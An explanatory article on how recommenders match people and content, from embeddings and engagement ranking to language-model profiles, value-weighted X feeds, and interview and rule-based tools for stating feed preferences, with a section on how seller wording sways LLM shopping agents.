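# Matching people and content through natural language, and how reliably language models model preferences

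## How matching people and content through text works

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, films, products or jobs, for a particular person. The first ones appeared in the mid-1990s, when readers of Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum, could no longer keep up with the number of posts. One of them, GroupLens, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke and tried to predict which other posts each reader would rate highly, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*. Large services still work by prediction, but they now rely much more on behaviour, such as clicks, purchases and watching time, than on ratings.

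In a newer kind of recommender, a language model compares a written description of each item with a written description of what a person wants, then ranks the items by how well they match. Chat assistants that remember their users rely on a similar written description of each user.

### How an ordinary recommender learns

Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a course page for engineers, divides recommendation into three stages. Candidate generation narrows a huge catalogue to a small pool, such as from billions of YouTube videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more precise model then scores the pool and picks around ten items to show. The last stage adjusts the list, for instance by removing items the person has explicitly disliked or moving fresher ones up.

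The first two stages need a number for how well an item suits a person. The usual way to get one is to give every item and every person an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a text, item or person, so that similar things lie close together. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, set out the classic method, which they had used in winning entries to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Each film $i$ has a vector $q_i$ and each user $u$ a vector $p_u$, perhaps 20 to 100 numbers long. The predicted rating is their dot product, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

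$$\hat{r}_{ui} = q_i^{T} p_u$$

Suppose the first entry stood for seriousness and the second for action. A film at (0.9, −0.2) and a viewer at (0.8, 0.5) would give 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62, a decent match. In practice nobody decides what the entries stand for. The training program compares each known rating with its prediction and adjusts both vectors to reduce the error, with a penalty on large values so that the vectors do not just memorise the data. Koren and colleagues found that some dimensions matched distinctions a film fan would recognise, such as lowbrow comedy versus serious drama, but warned that others can be completely uninterpretable.

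Closeness can be measured in more than one way. Google's *Candidate generation overview* notes that the dot product favours long vectors and that popular items tend to get long vectors, so a system that doesn't correct for this ends up recommending whatever is popular. Cosine similarity removes that advantage by measuring only the angle between two vectors.

X (2026), the social network that used to be Twitter, describes much the same machinery in the notes to its published feed code. One model turns a person's history into an embedding, another does the same for posts, and the posts with the highest dot products join recent posts from followed accounts as candidates. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then estimates how likely the person is to like each post, reply to it, linger on it, mute its author and so on. The feed ranks mainly by a weighted sum:

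$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Muting, blocking and reporting carry negative weights. No term stands for what the person would say they want to read.

The person could not easily correct this either. Their vector is a list of decimals, and they could not predict what changing the fortieth from 0.31 to 0.40 would do. Publishing the code does not help much. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, called X's release less transparent than it might seem, because a learned model now selects the content, whereas earlier versions exposed some preferences directly in the code. New users face a further problem, known as cold start. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System* (Raja, Vats and colleagues, 2025) explains that a person with no history has a badly initialised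 vector or none at all.

### Why clicks and wishes come apart

This matters more because people's behaviour doesn't reliably show what they want. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the assumption that choosing one option over another shows a preference for it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces the idea to Paul Samuelson in 1938. In a recommender, a revealed preference is what a person's clicks, purchases or watching time suggest they want, while a stated preference is what they say they want.

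Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the gap with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl without thinking. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it, when the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach. In their model of a feed, each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". Whenever a post appeals to system 1, the user goes straight to the next post. System 2 can consider leaving only when a post doesn't appeal to system 1.

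Some invented numbers show what follows. Say a person opens a feed wanting five posts on average, and gets nothing from any post after that. Let $p$ be the chance that a post triggers the impulse to carry on. The expected overrun is then $p/(1-p)$ posts. At $p = 0.5$ that is one extra post and a session of six. At $p = 0.9$ it is nine extra posts and a session of fourteen. The visit has more than doubled in length and the person has gained nothing from the difference. A platform that takes time spent as a sign of happiness would count this as a success, and the total alone would look the same if the person had actually wanted more posts. (Kleinberg and colleagues take the reflective self's preferences to be the real ones. That is a choice, though a reasonable one for a person who complains about their own scrolling.)

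There is evidence that this problem occurs in practice. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied twenty young American social media users who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The study screened out people who showed no such gap, so its interviews are more useful for explaining the gap than for showing how common it is.

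Stated preferences may not be people's true preferences. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) notes that people cannot reliably report their preferences even in simple settings. They also often have no settled preference about things they have never come across, and form one partly by using the system. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content but may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

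Language models add a third kind, the inferred preference, which a model attributes to a person who has not stated it. For example, a model may guess that someone "enjoys true crime" from a record that they "opened four articles about murder trials". When a paragraph contains both the guess and the person's own words, the wording may not show which is which.

### The case for plain language

Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning recommender systems as cause area* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the big feeds optimise for metrics only weakly correlated with what users care about. Among other remedies, they suggested a conversational recommender that people could tell about long-term goals, such as getting fit or spending more time with friends, and that would adjust its choices slightly to suit. They observed that customisation settings already existed but took so much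 effort to manage that almost nobody bothered. They favoured language because it carries more information per second than any other signal a single person can give a machine, and nearly everyone can use it.

The post argued for working on the problem, largely in the hope of benefiting AI alignment in general, and did not propose a design. It also claimed that recommenders cause social harm, but after a commenter objected, Vendrov and Nixon added a note in 2021 conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". The argument for letting people say what they want still holds, because it depends only on there being a difference between what people click on and what they want.

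In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and their Google colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the hidden vector with a short text about the person and recommending from that text alone. This text, called a natural-language profile, is a readable statement of what a person likes, dislikes, values or aims at, which a model uses to choose for them. They wanted it short so that it would be scrutable, meaning that the person can read, understand and correct it. In their design, one component writes the profile from ratings, reviews or behaviour, and another ranks items using only the profile.

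In a made-up example from Radlinski and colleagues, a profile generated from a handful of film ratings includes a dislike of romantic comedies. The user corrects this to a liking for more refined ones and makes some other changes, and the suggestions move from *The Waterboy* and *Mission to Mars* to *Roman Holiday* and *Arrival*. The researchers hoped for recommendations that were good enough and that people could steer, including towards aspirations that their past behaviour did not reflect. They did not claim that text would predict better than vectors.

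The only demonstration was a small one, in which LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, was given three sample requests with matching films and then a new request, such as one for funny films about space exploration. LaMDA produced sensible titles with reasons, but it wrongly described *Se7en* as a film that reveals its killer from the beginning. Each request also covered a single narrow taste, whereas a real profile has to cover a person's whole range. Matching content to a profile is therefore a different problem from search. A search result should satisfy every condition in the query, but an article for someone who likes both astronomy and cooking need not involve both.

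Later language models made both components workable. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) replaced user embeddings with profiles that a language model wrote from people's reviews. These profiles captured dislikes poorly. The average rating in the data was 4 out of 5, so the vast majority of profiles contained only likes. *SteerEval* (January 2026) reported that most work on such recommenders had found them about as accurate as existing systems, and sometimes more accurate. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) instead kept a conventional recommender and added plain-language control to it.

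A recommender can now also rank items by asking a language model to read a profile and an item description and rate how well they match. This is called LLM scoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (Que, Jin et al., 2026) uses a version of it to grade other recommenders. The prompt contains a person's history in words and one candidate item. The model must infer the person's preferences, give a one-sentence reason, and then answer 1 for a match or 0 for a miss. The default answer is 0, because language models tend to approve too many items.

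A written reason is helpful, but it is weak evidence that a judgement is sound. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) warns of model judges that rationalise, and in matching such a judge would argue plausibly for a match the person would not recognise. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges which give the same verdict on a repeated question can still be severely biased by the order of the options. Better models reduce that bias but don't remove it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

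### Four steps and one reader

A text-based recommender describes the item, describes the person, scores the fit, and updates the record. For example, a reader might tell a news app, "more long science articles, nothing about true crime". The app has four articles to choose from: a long feature on how eels migrate, a short notice about a new planet, a long piece on geneticists who use family-tree databases to identify murderers, and a recap of a podcast about a disappearance.

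Each article needs an **item description**, the text or labels that represent it in the comparison. If the system uses only headlines, and the eel feature has the headline "The Long Way Home", the description won't show that the article is about science. Length has to be supplied separately, since a summary of a long article looks much like a summary of a short one. The genetics piece was filed under Science by its publisher, and a description built from that label would leave out the murders.

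**Describing the person.** The simplest profile is the request itself. A system with access to the reader's history might add that they read a lot of biology and often open stories about unsolved killings late at night. The second detail accurately reports their clicks but conflicts with their request to avoid true crime. A model that tries to reconcile the two may write "prefers science to crime", which turns a ban into a mild preference. The request also leaves unclear whether a history of Victorian poisoning counts as true crime. The system can guess, or it can ask, which is one form of elicitation (drawing out preferences through questions, examples or an interview).

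**Scoring the fit.** Comparing embeddings of the two texts is quick, but it handles "nothing about true crime" badly, because mentioning crime at all can pull crime stories closer. An LLM should score the eels piece and the podcast recap correctly with ease. It could accept or reject the genetics piece, and it can write a fluent reason for either answer. The system can check "nothing about true crime" one article at a time, but "more" compares the whole feed with what the reader has been getting. A judge that sees a single article can't tell whether the reader is now getting more science than last week. The planet notice is short and about science, but whether it belongs probably depends on what else is on the page.

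**Update the record.** A month later the reader opens the genetics piece and then two reports from a murder trial. The reader may no longer want the ban, the trial may be local news, or someone else may have picked up the phone. If the system rewrites the profile at once, it overrules the reader on the basis of three clicks. If it never rewrites the profile, the result is preference drift, a gap that opens over time between the recorded preference and the present one. Radlinski and colleagues suggested dividing the profile into what the person has stated or confirmed and what the system has inferred but not yet checked. That would at least keep the trial reports from cancelling the request without the reader's knowledge. It would not settle what the clicks mean, which is harder to judge because they also depend on what the system chose to show. A reader who sees mostly long science articles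 will mostly click on long science articles, even if they would have enjoyed other things.

A chat assistant with a memory goes through the same steps, with answers instead of articles. Suppose the reader asks for a podcast for their father, who loves detective stories, and the assistant leaves out every true-crime show because of the line in the profile. The line is still correct about the reader, but applying it here is over-personalisation, which means using a recorded preference where it is irrelevant or makes the answer worse.

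## Describing the content

A text-based recommender can match only what an item's description contains. To describe the eel article, the news app can give the model the whole article, a summary, a few topic tags, or scores on named qualities, such as how strongly the piece expresses care for others.

Giving the model the whole text preserves all the information, but the model then also reacts to length, tone and subject, whether or not those matter to the reader. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, gave three language models pools of 100 posts from X and had them recommend ten from each. In the simplest version, the models had only the text of the posts and no description of a reader. They tended to pick longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. The share of posts about news and social issues was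 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they picked than among those they didn't. Older people write more posts of that kind, so authors aged 65 and over were overrepresented in the recommendations, although the models had no information about anyone's age. These tendencies were much stronger when the instructions asked for controversial posts than when they asked for popular ones, so a reader's profile would probably shift them too, though the experiment did not test that.

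Generated summaries are shorter than the originals and all have the same form, so scoring thousands of them takes less compute. They can also add facts that the originals leave out. But the model has to predict which details will matter, usually before anyone knows who the reader is. For example, a one-line summary of the genetics article could omit the murders, as its Science label did.

Topic tags take even less work to produce, and a person can check them at a glance. They show what a post is about but not its attitude, so a post celebrating a fox hunt and a post condemning it could both be tagged "hunting". Scoring posts on named values is one way to record the difference, and the scores can later help describe a person by what they have read.

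### Scoring posts on nineteen values

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, reordered people's X feeds by the values the posts expressed. They took the values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which lists 19 that people in many cultures recognise, including caring, tradition, achievement, pleasure and personal security. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as caring and concern for everyone's welfare, have similar motives, and values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

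GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scores each post on all 19 values at once. The prompt contains a definition of each value, two posts that the researchers scored by hand, and the new post with its images and a description of any links. A score of 1 means that the post reflects the value a little, and 6 means strongly. A post gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the value or contradicts it. A post mocking church weddings and a post about football would both get 0 for tradition, so a person who asks for more tradition can't push the mocking post below the football post.

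The person then gives each value a weight between −1 (less of this) and 1 (more of this), with 0 as the default. A post's total is the dot product of its value scores and the person's weights, as in an ordinary recommender, except that every entry now has a name:

$$s_i = \sum_{v=1}^{19} w_v \, r_{i,v}$$

Here $r_{i,v}$ is the score of post $i$ on value $v$, and $w_v$ is the weight. The feed shows the highest totals first, and tied posts keep the order X gave them.

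Suppose someone sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1, and leaves everything else at 0. The posts below and their value scores come from Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who scored the first post by hand and the other two with GPT-4o.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new White House initiative on women's health research | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
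| A tour of Tesla's computing cluster | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| How the writer rose to vice-president at Amazon | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 × 0.5 − 3 × 1 = 0 |

The Amazon post has the highest score for achievement but ranks last because its score for power cancels the gain. If GPT-4o had missed the power in the post and given power a 0, the post would have scored 3 and ranked above the Tesla post.

Adding up scores also favours posts that touch on many values. For someone who sets five values to 1, a post that scores 2 on all five (a total of 10) ranks above a post that scores 6 on one and 0 on the rest. The slider weights cannot express conditions, such as wanting caring and public safety to count only in political posts.

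To check GPT-4o's labels, the researchers compared them with human scores on 4,562 posts, each scored by at least four people. GPT-4o's scores were on average 0.95 points away from the average human score, while a single person's were 1.07 points away from the average of the other people's. GPT-4o did slightly worse than a person on only three values: novelty, pleasure and achievement. The paper also finds that pleasure and novelty are the strongest values in X's ordinary feed. GPT-4o's labels for both are worse than a person's, but by at most 0.21 points, so this finding probably stands.

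### Whether people recognise the result

In the first of two experiments, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values, and a browser extension collected posts from their feeds. Each person then compared two unlabelled lists of twenty posts. One was in X's order, and the other ranked posts by how high they scored on a single value the person held strongly. People correctly identified the list containing more of that value in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 89.7% for caring, 62.0% for freedom to determine one's own actions, and 47.1%, no better than guessing, for avoiding upsetting other people.

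In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and then tried to tell their own feed from X's. They were right in 63.4% of trials, where guessing would again give 50%. Those who had moved one slider were right in 72.6% of trials, and those who had moved more than one in 61.5%. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise their feed, they recognised it in about 52% of trials in the first experiment and 27% in the second.

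That result is modest. Both experiments mainly tested whether people could identify the feed, which is a weaker test than whether they preferred it, and each person took part in a single session. The method does reorder the feed substantially, as the new order had almost no correlation with X's.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also had thirteen other people talk aloud while they set the sliders. One turned up achievement to get more posts about AI, which a topic tag would have done more directly. Another cared about nature but turned it down, because on Twitter "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it". Even a perfectly accurate label for nature might not have helped, since this person objected to how other users would respond.

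### Alexandria's larger library

Schwartz's list has no entry for humour, accuracy or spam, though people have views about all three. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that lets people rank their X feed by any of 78 values. The researchers began with 145 values from six published lists, three from psychology and three about social media or recommenders. They kept a value only if a model could judge it from the content of a single post, which ruled out "Control over your recommender" and "Diversity of Content" but not "Compassion". They also dropped values that depend heavily on the individual, such as "Personal Preferences", leaving 111 values.

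They then trimmed each definition to fit a prompt and had a language model label posts from 100 people's feeds. Where the labels for two values correlated at 0.6 or more, they merged the two and kept whichever came first in the list. Each of the remaining 78 values became a classifier, here a prompt that makes GPT-4o-mini label a post 0 (value absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The ranking uses the same weighted sum as before.

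Dropping diversity was a loss, though an unavoidable one, because the method labels one post at a time and only a feed can be diverse. The news reader's request for "more" long science articles has the same problem.

Kolluri and colleagues checked the labels on twelve values, two from each list, with five people scoring 30 posts for each value. The model agreed with them 81.2% of the time on whether the value was present, and its average error was smaller than a single person's (0.45 against 0.61 on the three-point scale). The check did not cover most of the values in the library, so assuming the same accuracy for those is an extrapolation.

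In the first study, Kolluri and colleagues interviewed twelve people, who tried one of the six lists and then the full library. Ten preferred the library, though they always tried it second, after some practice. The second study gave 257 people ten minutes with either the library or a single list. People with the library set weights for around 38 of its values on average, about half, and almost a third of them used even the least popular value. They also seem to have been more precise. "Equality" had an average weight of 0.50 among people who had only a list containing it, but 0.07 among people with the library, who could choose neighbours such as "Broadminded" instead. People with a single list named 84 values that they found missing, and the library had a counterpart for 55.

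This is good evidence that people want different things and that a short list leaves some of those things out, but weaker evidence that a long list gives people control. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' experiment, recognition fell as soon as people moved a second slider, so probably few people could follow the effect of 38 sliders.

### Disagreement over what a post expresses

Both systems give each post the same scores for every reader. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, tested whether readers agree on such scores. After some training and a short test, 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts from X on Schwartz's 19 values. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed concern for everyone's welfare, and nobody thought it expressed tradition. They disagreed substantially about humility, with only some reading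 the post as a reminder not to be too sure about other people.

The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put the 19 values in the same order for a post and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The average was 0.201 between two people and 0.165 between a person and GPT-4o. The measure tends to give low scores because most values get a 0 on most posts, so a single stray point can change the order a lot. It also doesn't count the perfect agreement between two people who both give a post all zeros. Comparing the two averages is therefore more informative than looking at either one alone.

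This result can be consistent with the earlier check, in which GPT-4o came closer to the average human score than a single person did. An average smooths out individual readings, so a model that gives middling scores will be close to the average without matching anyone in particular. The earlier check shows that GPT-4o is a decent stand-in for a crowd, but someone who sets a slider for humility presumably wants what they themselves would call humility.

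Epstein and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on the average ratings for 600 posts about which people largely agreed. This raised its correlation with individual people's ratings to 0.294. Then they adjusted the scores for each person using 25 calibration questions, each asking how far a particular post reflects a particular value. To choose the questions, they had 51 people rate the same 30 posts and picked the combinations of post and value that best captured how those people differed. For each value, a separate statistical model predicts the person's score from the fine-tuned model's score and their 25 answers. This adjustment raised the correlation to 0.334.

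Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning, which is the same for everyone. The calibration answers added 0.04. The test used new posts but not new people, so the statistical models had already learned from other ratings by the same individuals. A newcomer who answers the 25 questions might gain less. Still, the questions take little effort to answer, and the calibration made its largest changes to humility, caring and dependability, the values people disagreed about most.

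Caring was nevertheless one of the values that people recognised most easily in their reordered feeds, probably because a feed contains twenty posts. A reader who disagrees with the label on six of them can still notice that the list as a whole is kinder. Value labels should therefore be good enough to change the mix of a feed, but much less reliable for deciding whether a particular post belongs in it.

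### Text written by an interested party

The errors so far have been unintentional. But the person who writes an item's text often benefits when a model picks that item, and several experiments show that changing only the wording can change which item the model picks.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop in which a language model chose one of eight products. A second model, acting for one seller, then rewrote the description of that seller's product under instructions not to invent features, and nothing else changed. The product's share of purchases rose by roughly three to six percentage points on average, depending on which model did the shopping. In three quarters of cases there was no detectable change, and in the rest the gain ranged from about 9 points to more than 20.

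*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) showed that sellers can also charge more for a product when its description is well worded. The researchers gave a model two closely matched products, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase is what the sentence is worth to the seller. With GPT-4o, it ranged from almost nothing for "Only a few left in stock" to about a fifth of the price for a recommendation by experts. Other models reacted differently, and for some, the expert recommendation was worth very little.

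Some of this is reasonable. A careful human shopper might also pay more for something experts recommend, and GPT-4o largely ignored audio experts who recommended a coffee machine. But GPT-4o would accept a price more than 20% higher for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for headphones that 1 in 10 buyers return, even though both descriptions state the same fact. Rewriting one product's description without changing any facts raised the premium GPT-4o would accept from about 2% to 8%.

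Praise can even make a model choose something that won't do the job. In *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), a model had to pick one of two software tools for a task. Combining several kinds of uncheckable praise, such as calling a tool "world-class", raised the tool's chance of being picked by about 43 percentage points. The smaller of the two models in the main tests picked a tool with too little capacity for the task 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it. Praise never led to the choice of a tool that covered the wrong region or language, so the weakness seems to be in comparing numbers. Both models were small ones from OpenAI, and GPT-4o is old by now, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

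None of these experiments gave the model a full profile of the buyer, though doing so might help. When Allouah and colleagues told the shopping model to put price first, it gave less weight to the shop's "Overall Pick" badge. General warnings seem to have less effect. Wang found that telling models that some tools came from commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one in five.

Changing the item description worked better. When Wang listed each tool's limits in structured fields and removed the sales text, the smaller model chose correctly on numerical limits 88% of the time, up from 49%. A shop could do the same with prices, sizes and battery life. This would be harder for a social network, because a post has few such facts, and any score for caring or humility has to come from words the author chose.

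## Helping people say what they want

The other text in the comparison describes the person, and the obvious way to get it is to ask them to type it. People usually leave a lot out. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had people describe a feed they would like on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. One sports fan asked for scores, injury reports and trade rumours and got a feed mostly about soccer, but they followed American football, basketball and baseball. Another person asked for news about "my community" without saying where that was. A third asked for very funny videos with good jokes, then preferred the feed with more political satire.

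The sports fan probably thought the choice of sports was obvious, and the comedy fan may not have known that satire mattered until they saw it. Popowski and colleagues relate such gaps to two findings from psychology: people plan as if everything will go well, and they think they understand things in detail until they have to explain them. People are especially likely to forget to mention what they don't want. One participant was glad not to see a dog being sick, for example, but hardly anyone who asks for animal posts thinks to rule that out.

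### Letting a model ask the questions

Librarians treat a reader's first request as provisional and ask questions until they know what the reader wants. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) proposed having a language model question users in a similar way. In the published version, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who says they like tennis articles. That person might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve, and a single question would show which.

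They tried three ways of asking. The model could make up an item, such as an article about fusion cuisine, and ask whether the person would read it. It could ask a yes-or-no question, or an open one about hobbies. Made-up items show people cases they would not have thought of, while open questions can bring in much more information but are harder to answer. Li and colleagues describe the aim as making this sum as small as possible:

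$$\alpha \, C(s) + \beta \, A(f, \hat{f}(s))$$

Here $s$ is everything the person has told the system, and $C(s)$ is the effort that took, such as the number of words typed. $A$ is the distance between the person's real judgements $f$ and the model's predictions $\hat{f}(s)$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative importance of effort and accuracy. Another question is worth asking only if, under these weights, the improvement in the predictions outweighs the person's added effort.

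In their experiments, people spent five minutes with one method, and then they and the model separately judged the same new cases, such as 16 news articles. Open questions led to better predictions than labelled examples or prompts people wrote themselves, both for articles and for a task about checking email addresses. For moral judgements about stealing bread, open questions did about as well as prompts. People reported that answering questions took less effort than writing a prompt.

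Popowski and colleagues turned this into an interview for building a feed, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the interviewer. It has three main stages:

- **Purpose.** What should a post do for the reader, and how does the reader want to feel?
- **Relevance.** Which neighbouring topics belong in the feed, and which would spoil it?
- **Quality.** What tone, framing and level of detail does the reader like, and what puts them off?

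The model asks one question at a time and aims for two or three per stage. After each answer, the person marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. A separate prompt then checks whether the answers cover the stage's goals, and the model either asks more questions or moves to the next stage. At the end, the model asks whether anything is missing, and the person can correct the result.

The interviewer raises borderline cases by naming kinds of post in its questions, not by writing sample posts. For example, it asked someone who wanted food posts whether to include kitchen gadgets, grocery deals, cooking fails or restaurant gossip. These suggestions come from the model's general knowledge of what people post. It is instructed to stick to things that are common on Twitter or Bluesky, but it never looks at the available posts, so it can help someone describe a feed that those posts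 can't fill.

Participants often repeated the model's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. This saves typing, but it also means that the preferences recorded in the interview come partly from the model. Popowski and colleagues accept this. They argue that people often form their preferences during the conversation, so a system should present its suggestions as provisional.

### From answers to a feed

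At the end of the interview, the model writes a specification of the score each kind of post should get. One person had asked for unbiased, well-sourced news. Under the specification written after their interview, a short update on politics or the courts would score 0.8 to 1 if it had verified facts, some background and a link. An accurate summary without a link would score 0.3 to 0.5, and a rumour presented as fact would score 0.

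GPT-5 then drops posts outside a broad set of topics and, in a second pass, rates the rest from 0 to 1 against the specification. When a single prompt covered both steps, posts that broke a rule about topics could still score highly for their other qualities. For example, a long and careful article about a murder might reach the reader who had banned true crime.

To test the interview, Popowski and colleagues recruited 400 Americans who used X. Everyone first wrote a description of a feed. Half then did the interview, and the other half wrote a second description with advice that covered the same points. Each person saw the feeds from their two attempts side by side, rated the top twenty posts in each, and said which feed they preferred.

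| Second attempt | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The last column is almost the same for both groups, so the interview seems to have won over people who would otherwise have been indifferent. Written advice hardly helped, because many people changed little or didn't know what to add. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in their first feeds. In a feed of twenty posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked.

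This gain is real but small, and it depends on how the interview is run. An earlier version, tested on 102 people, produced no overall preference, with 40% favouring the interview feed and 38% their own. The researchers then told the interviewer to avoid excessive detail and added the importance ratings, but did not test the two changes separately. Participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured the one they had put more work into.

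Too much detail was the main reason the interview failed. One Star Wars fan got more Star Wars from their own short description than from the interview. In the earlier study, someone who mainly wanted positive posts ended up with a 170-word specification about high fashion, and preferred the first feed because it was more positive. A short request has an advantage here, because whatever the person bothered to type automatically comes first. (A model can also turn a short description of someone's tastes into a numerical value for every item.)

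### Showing people the rules

An interview produces a long text that the person may never look at again. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Bluesky that lets people see and edit each part of their feed. A person starts by describing the feed they want in a sentence or two. GPT-4o then suggests sources, such as accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds, and the person keeps, removes or adds to them. It also drafts short prompts about what to include and what to limit, and the person gives each one a strength, from "strongly preferred" to "never shown". Finally, the person chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity count.

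GPT-4o scores every post from 0 to 10 against the prompts, and the system removes those that score 0. Seven annotators checked a sample of posts and rated 70% as relevant or better, but said that 7% should have been excluded, so a "never shown" rule does not guarantee that unwanted posts stay hidden.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Twenty of the feeds mixed several topics, and fifteen included instructions to filter something out. One participant had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw politics. Bonsai let this participant follow researchers for their research and skip their political posts. Others enjoyed being able to like a post without worrying about how it would affect their feed.

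Four people kept refining their feeds and thought it was worth the effort. Five were happy with more or less the first version. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either gave up or built a different one. One of the six had asked for posts by people nearby, and Bonsai tried to build this feed although it had no location data. The study had no comparison group, so it is better evidence of what people try to do with such a tool than of how well the tool works.

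Some participants found it hard to put what they wanted into words. One couldn't describe their sense of humour. Another wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through it. If people can read their own profiles, they also need to be comfortable with what is written there.

Bonsai still relies on a language model's assessment of each post. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) gives the model a smaller role. A person can click on a word or an author in a post to turn it into a rule, or type a request in ordinary language, which the model translates into proposed rules. Each proposed rule takes effect only once the person accepts it. A fixed formula then orders the posts by recency and the weights of the rules they match. For example, giving posts about a favourite subject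 a weight of +2 moves them up without removing anything else.

The person can therefore see which rule moved a post and pause or delete that rule. The model still has some influence because it gives each post topic tags that the rules can match, and a missing tag can let an unwanted post through.

Rules that matched only exact words often failed. One participant wanted opinion pieces, which rarely include that term. Another excluded a dietary term, which emptied the feed, then got the posts back by letting the rule match topics by meaning. Ten people compared three versions of Pilot, each with more features than the last. Four found a simpler version more demanding than one with more features, mainly because mistakes were harder to fix. But the number who said the controls interfered with reading rose from one to three to five as features were added. In the version with every feature, only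 four wrote a request in ordinary language, while nine still used the simple buttons under each post.

The studies involved different people and tasks, so the comparison below rests on how each system works and on what its own users reported.

| | Feed interview | Bonsai | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | High, and includes things people had not thought of | High, if people can find the words | Lower, limited to words, authors, topics and weights |
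| Predictability | Low, because a model weighs a long text | Moderate, because people see the settings but often can't trace a post to its source | Highest, though several rules can combine in unexpected ways |
| Effort | A short interview at the start | Little at the start, more to refine | A little at a time, plus clearing out old rules |

A visible rule like Pilot's seems best for a strict ban, while an interview is more likely to get a useful answer about tone or purpose. All three systems judge posts one at a time, as the value-based feeds do, and six of Pilot's ten testers wanted more variety or balance but had no direct way to ask for it. Threads and Instagram have announced topic controls, and their designers will face many of the same choices.

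### Choosing the next question

People soon tire of questions, so a system has to choose them carefully, and it can also wait for a good moment to ask. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks about a video when it can't determine whether the video fits a stated preference. For example, someone who wants science facts might come across a clip about human culture. If they say they would like more clips like it, Compass widens its description of the preference.

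In a ten-day trial with 15 people, Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for people who had to take the initiative themselves. People also wanted to see a larger share of the videos with Compass (49.3% against 20.3%), but Barua and colleagues attribute this largely to another feature, which automatically imitated viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's recommendations. The trial is good evidence that people will answer questions when prompted, but weaker evidence that their answers improved the feed.

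A standard way to choose between questions is to estimate how much uncertainty each answer would remove. For a yes-or-no question, where $p$ is the chance of a yes, the uncertainty in bits is:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose the news app is 95% sure that its reader likes biology, but has no idea whether a history of Victorian poisoning counts as true crime. Asking about biology would remove only 0.29 bits of uncertainty, while asking about the poisonings would remove a full bit. But the second question isn't necessarily better, because the answer will hardly change the feed if the app gets only one article about poisoning a year.

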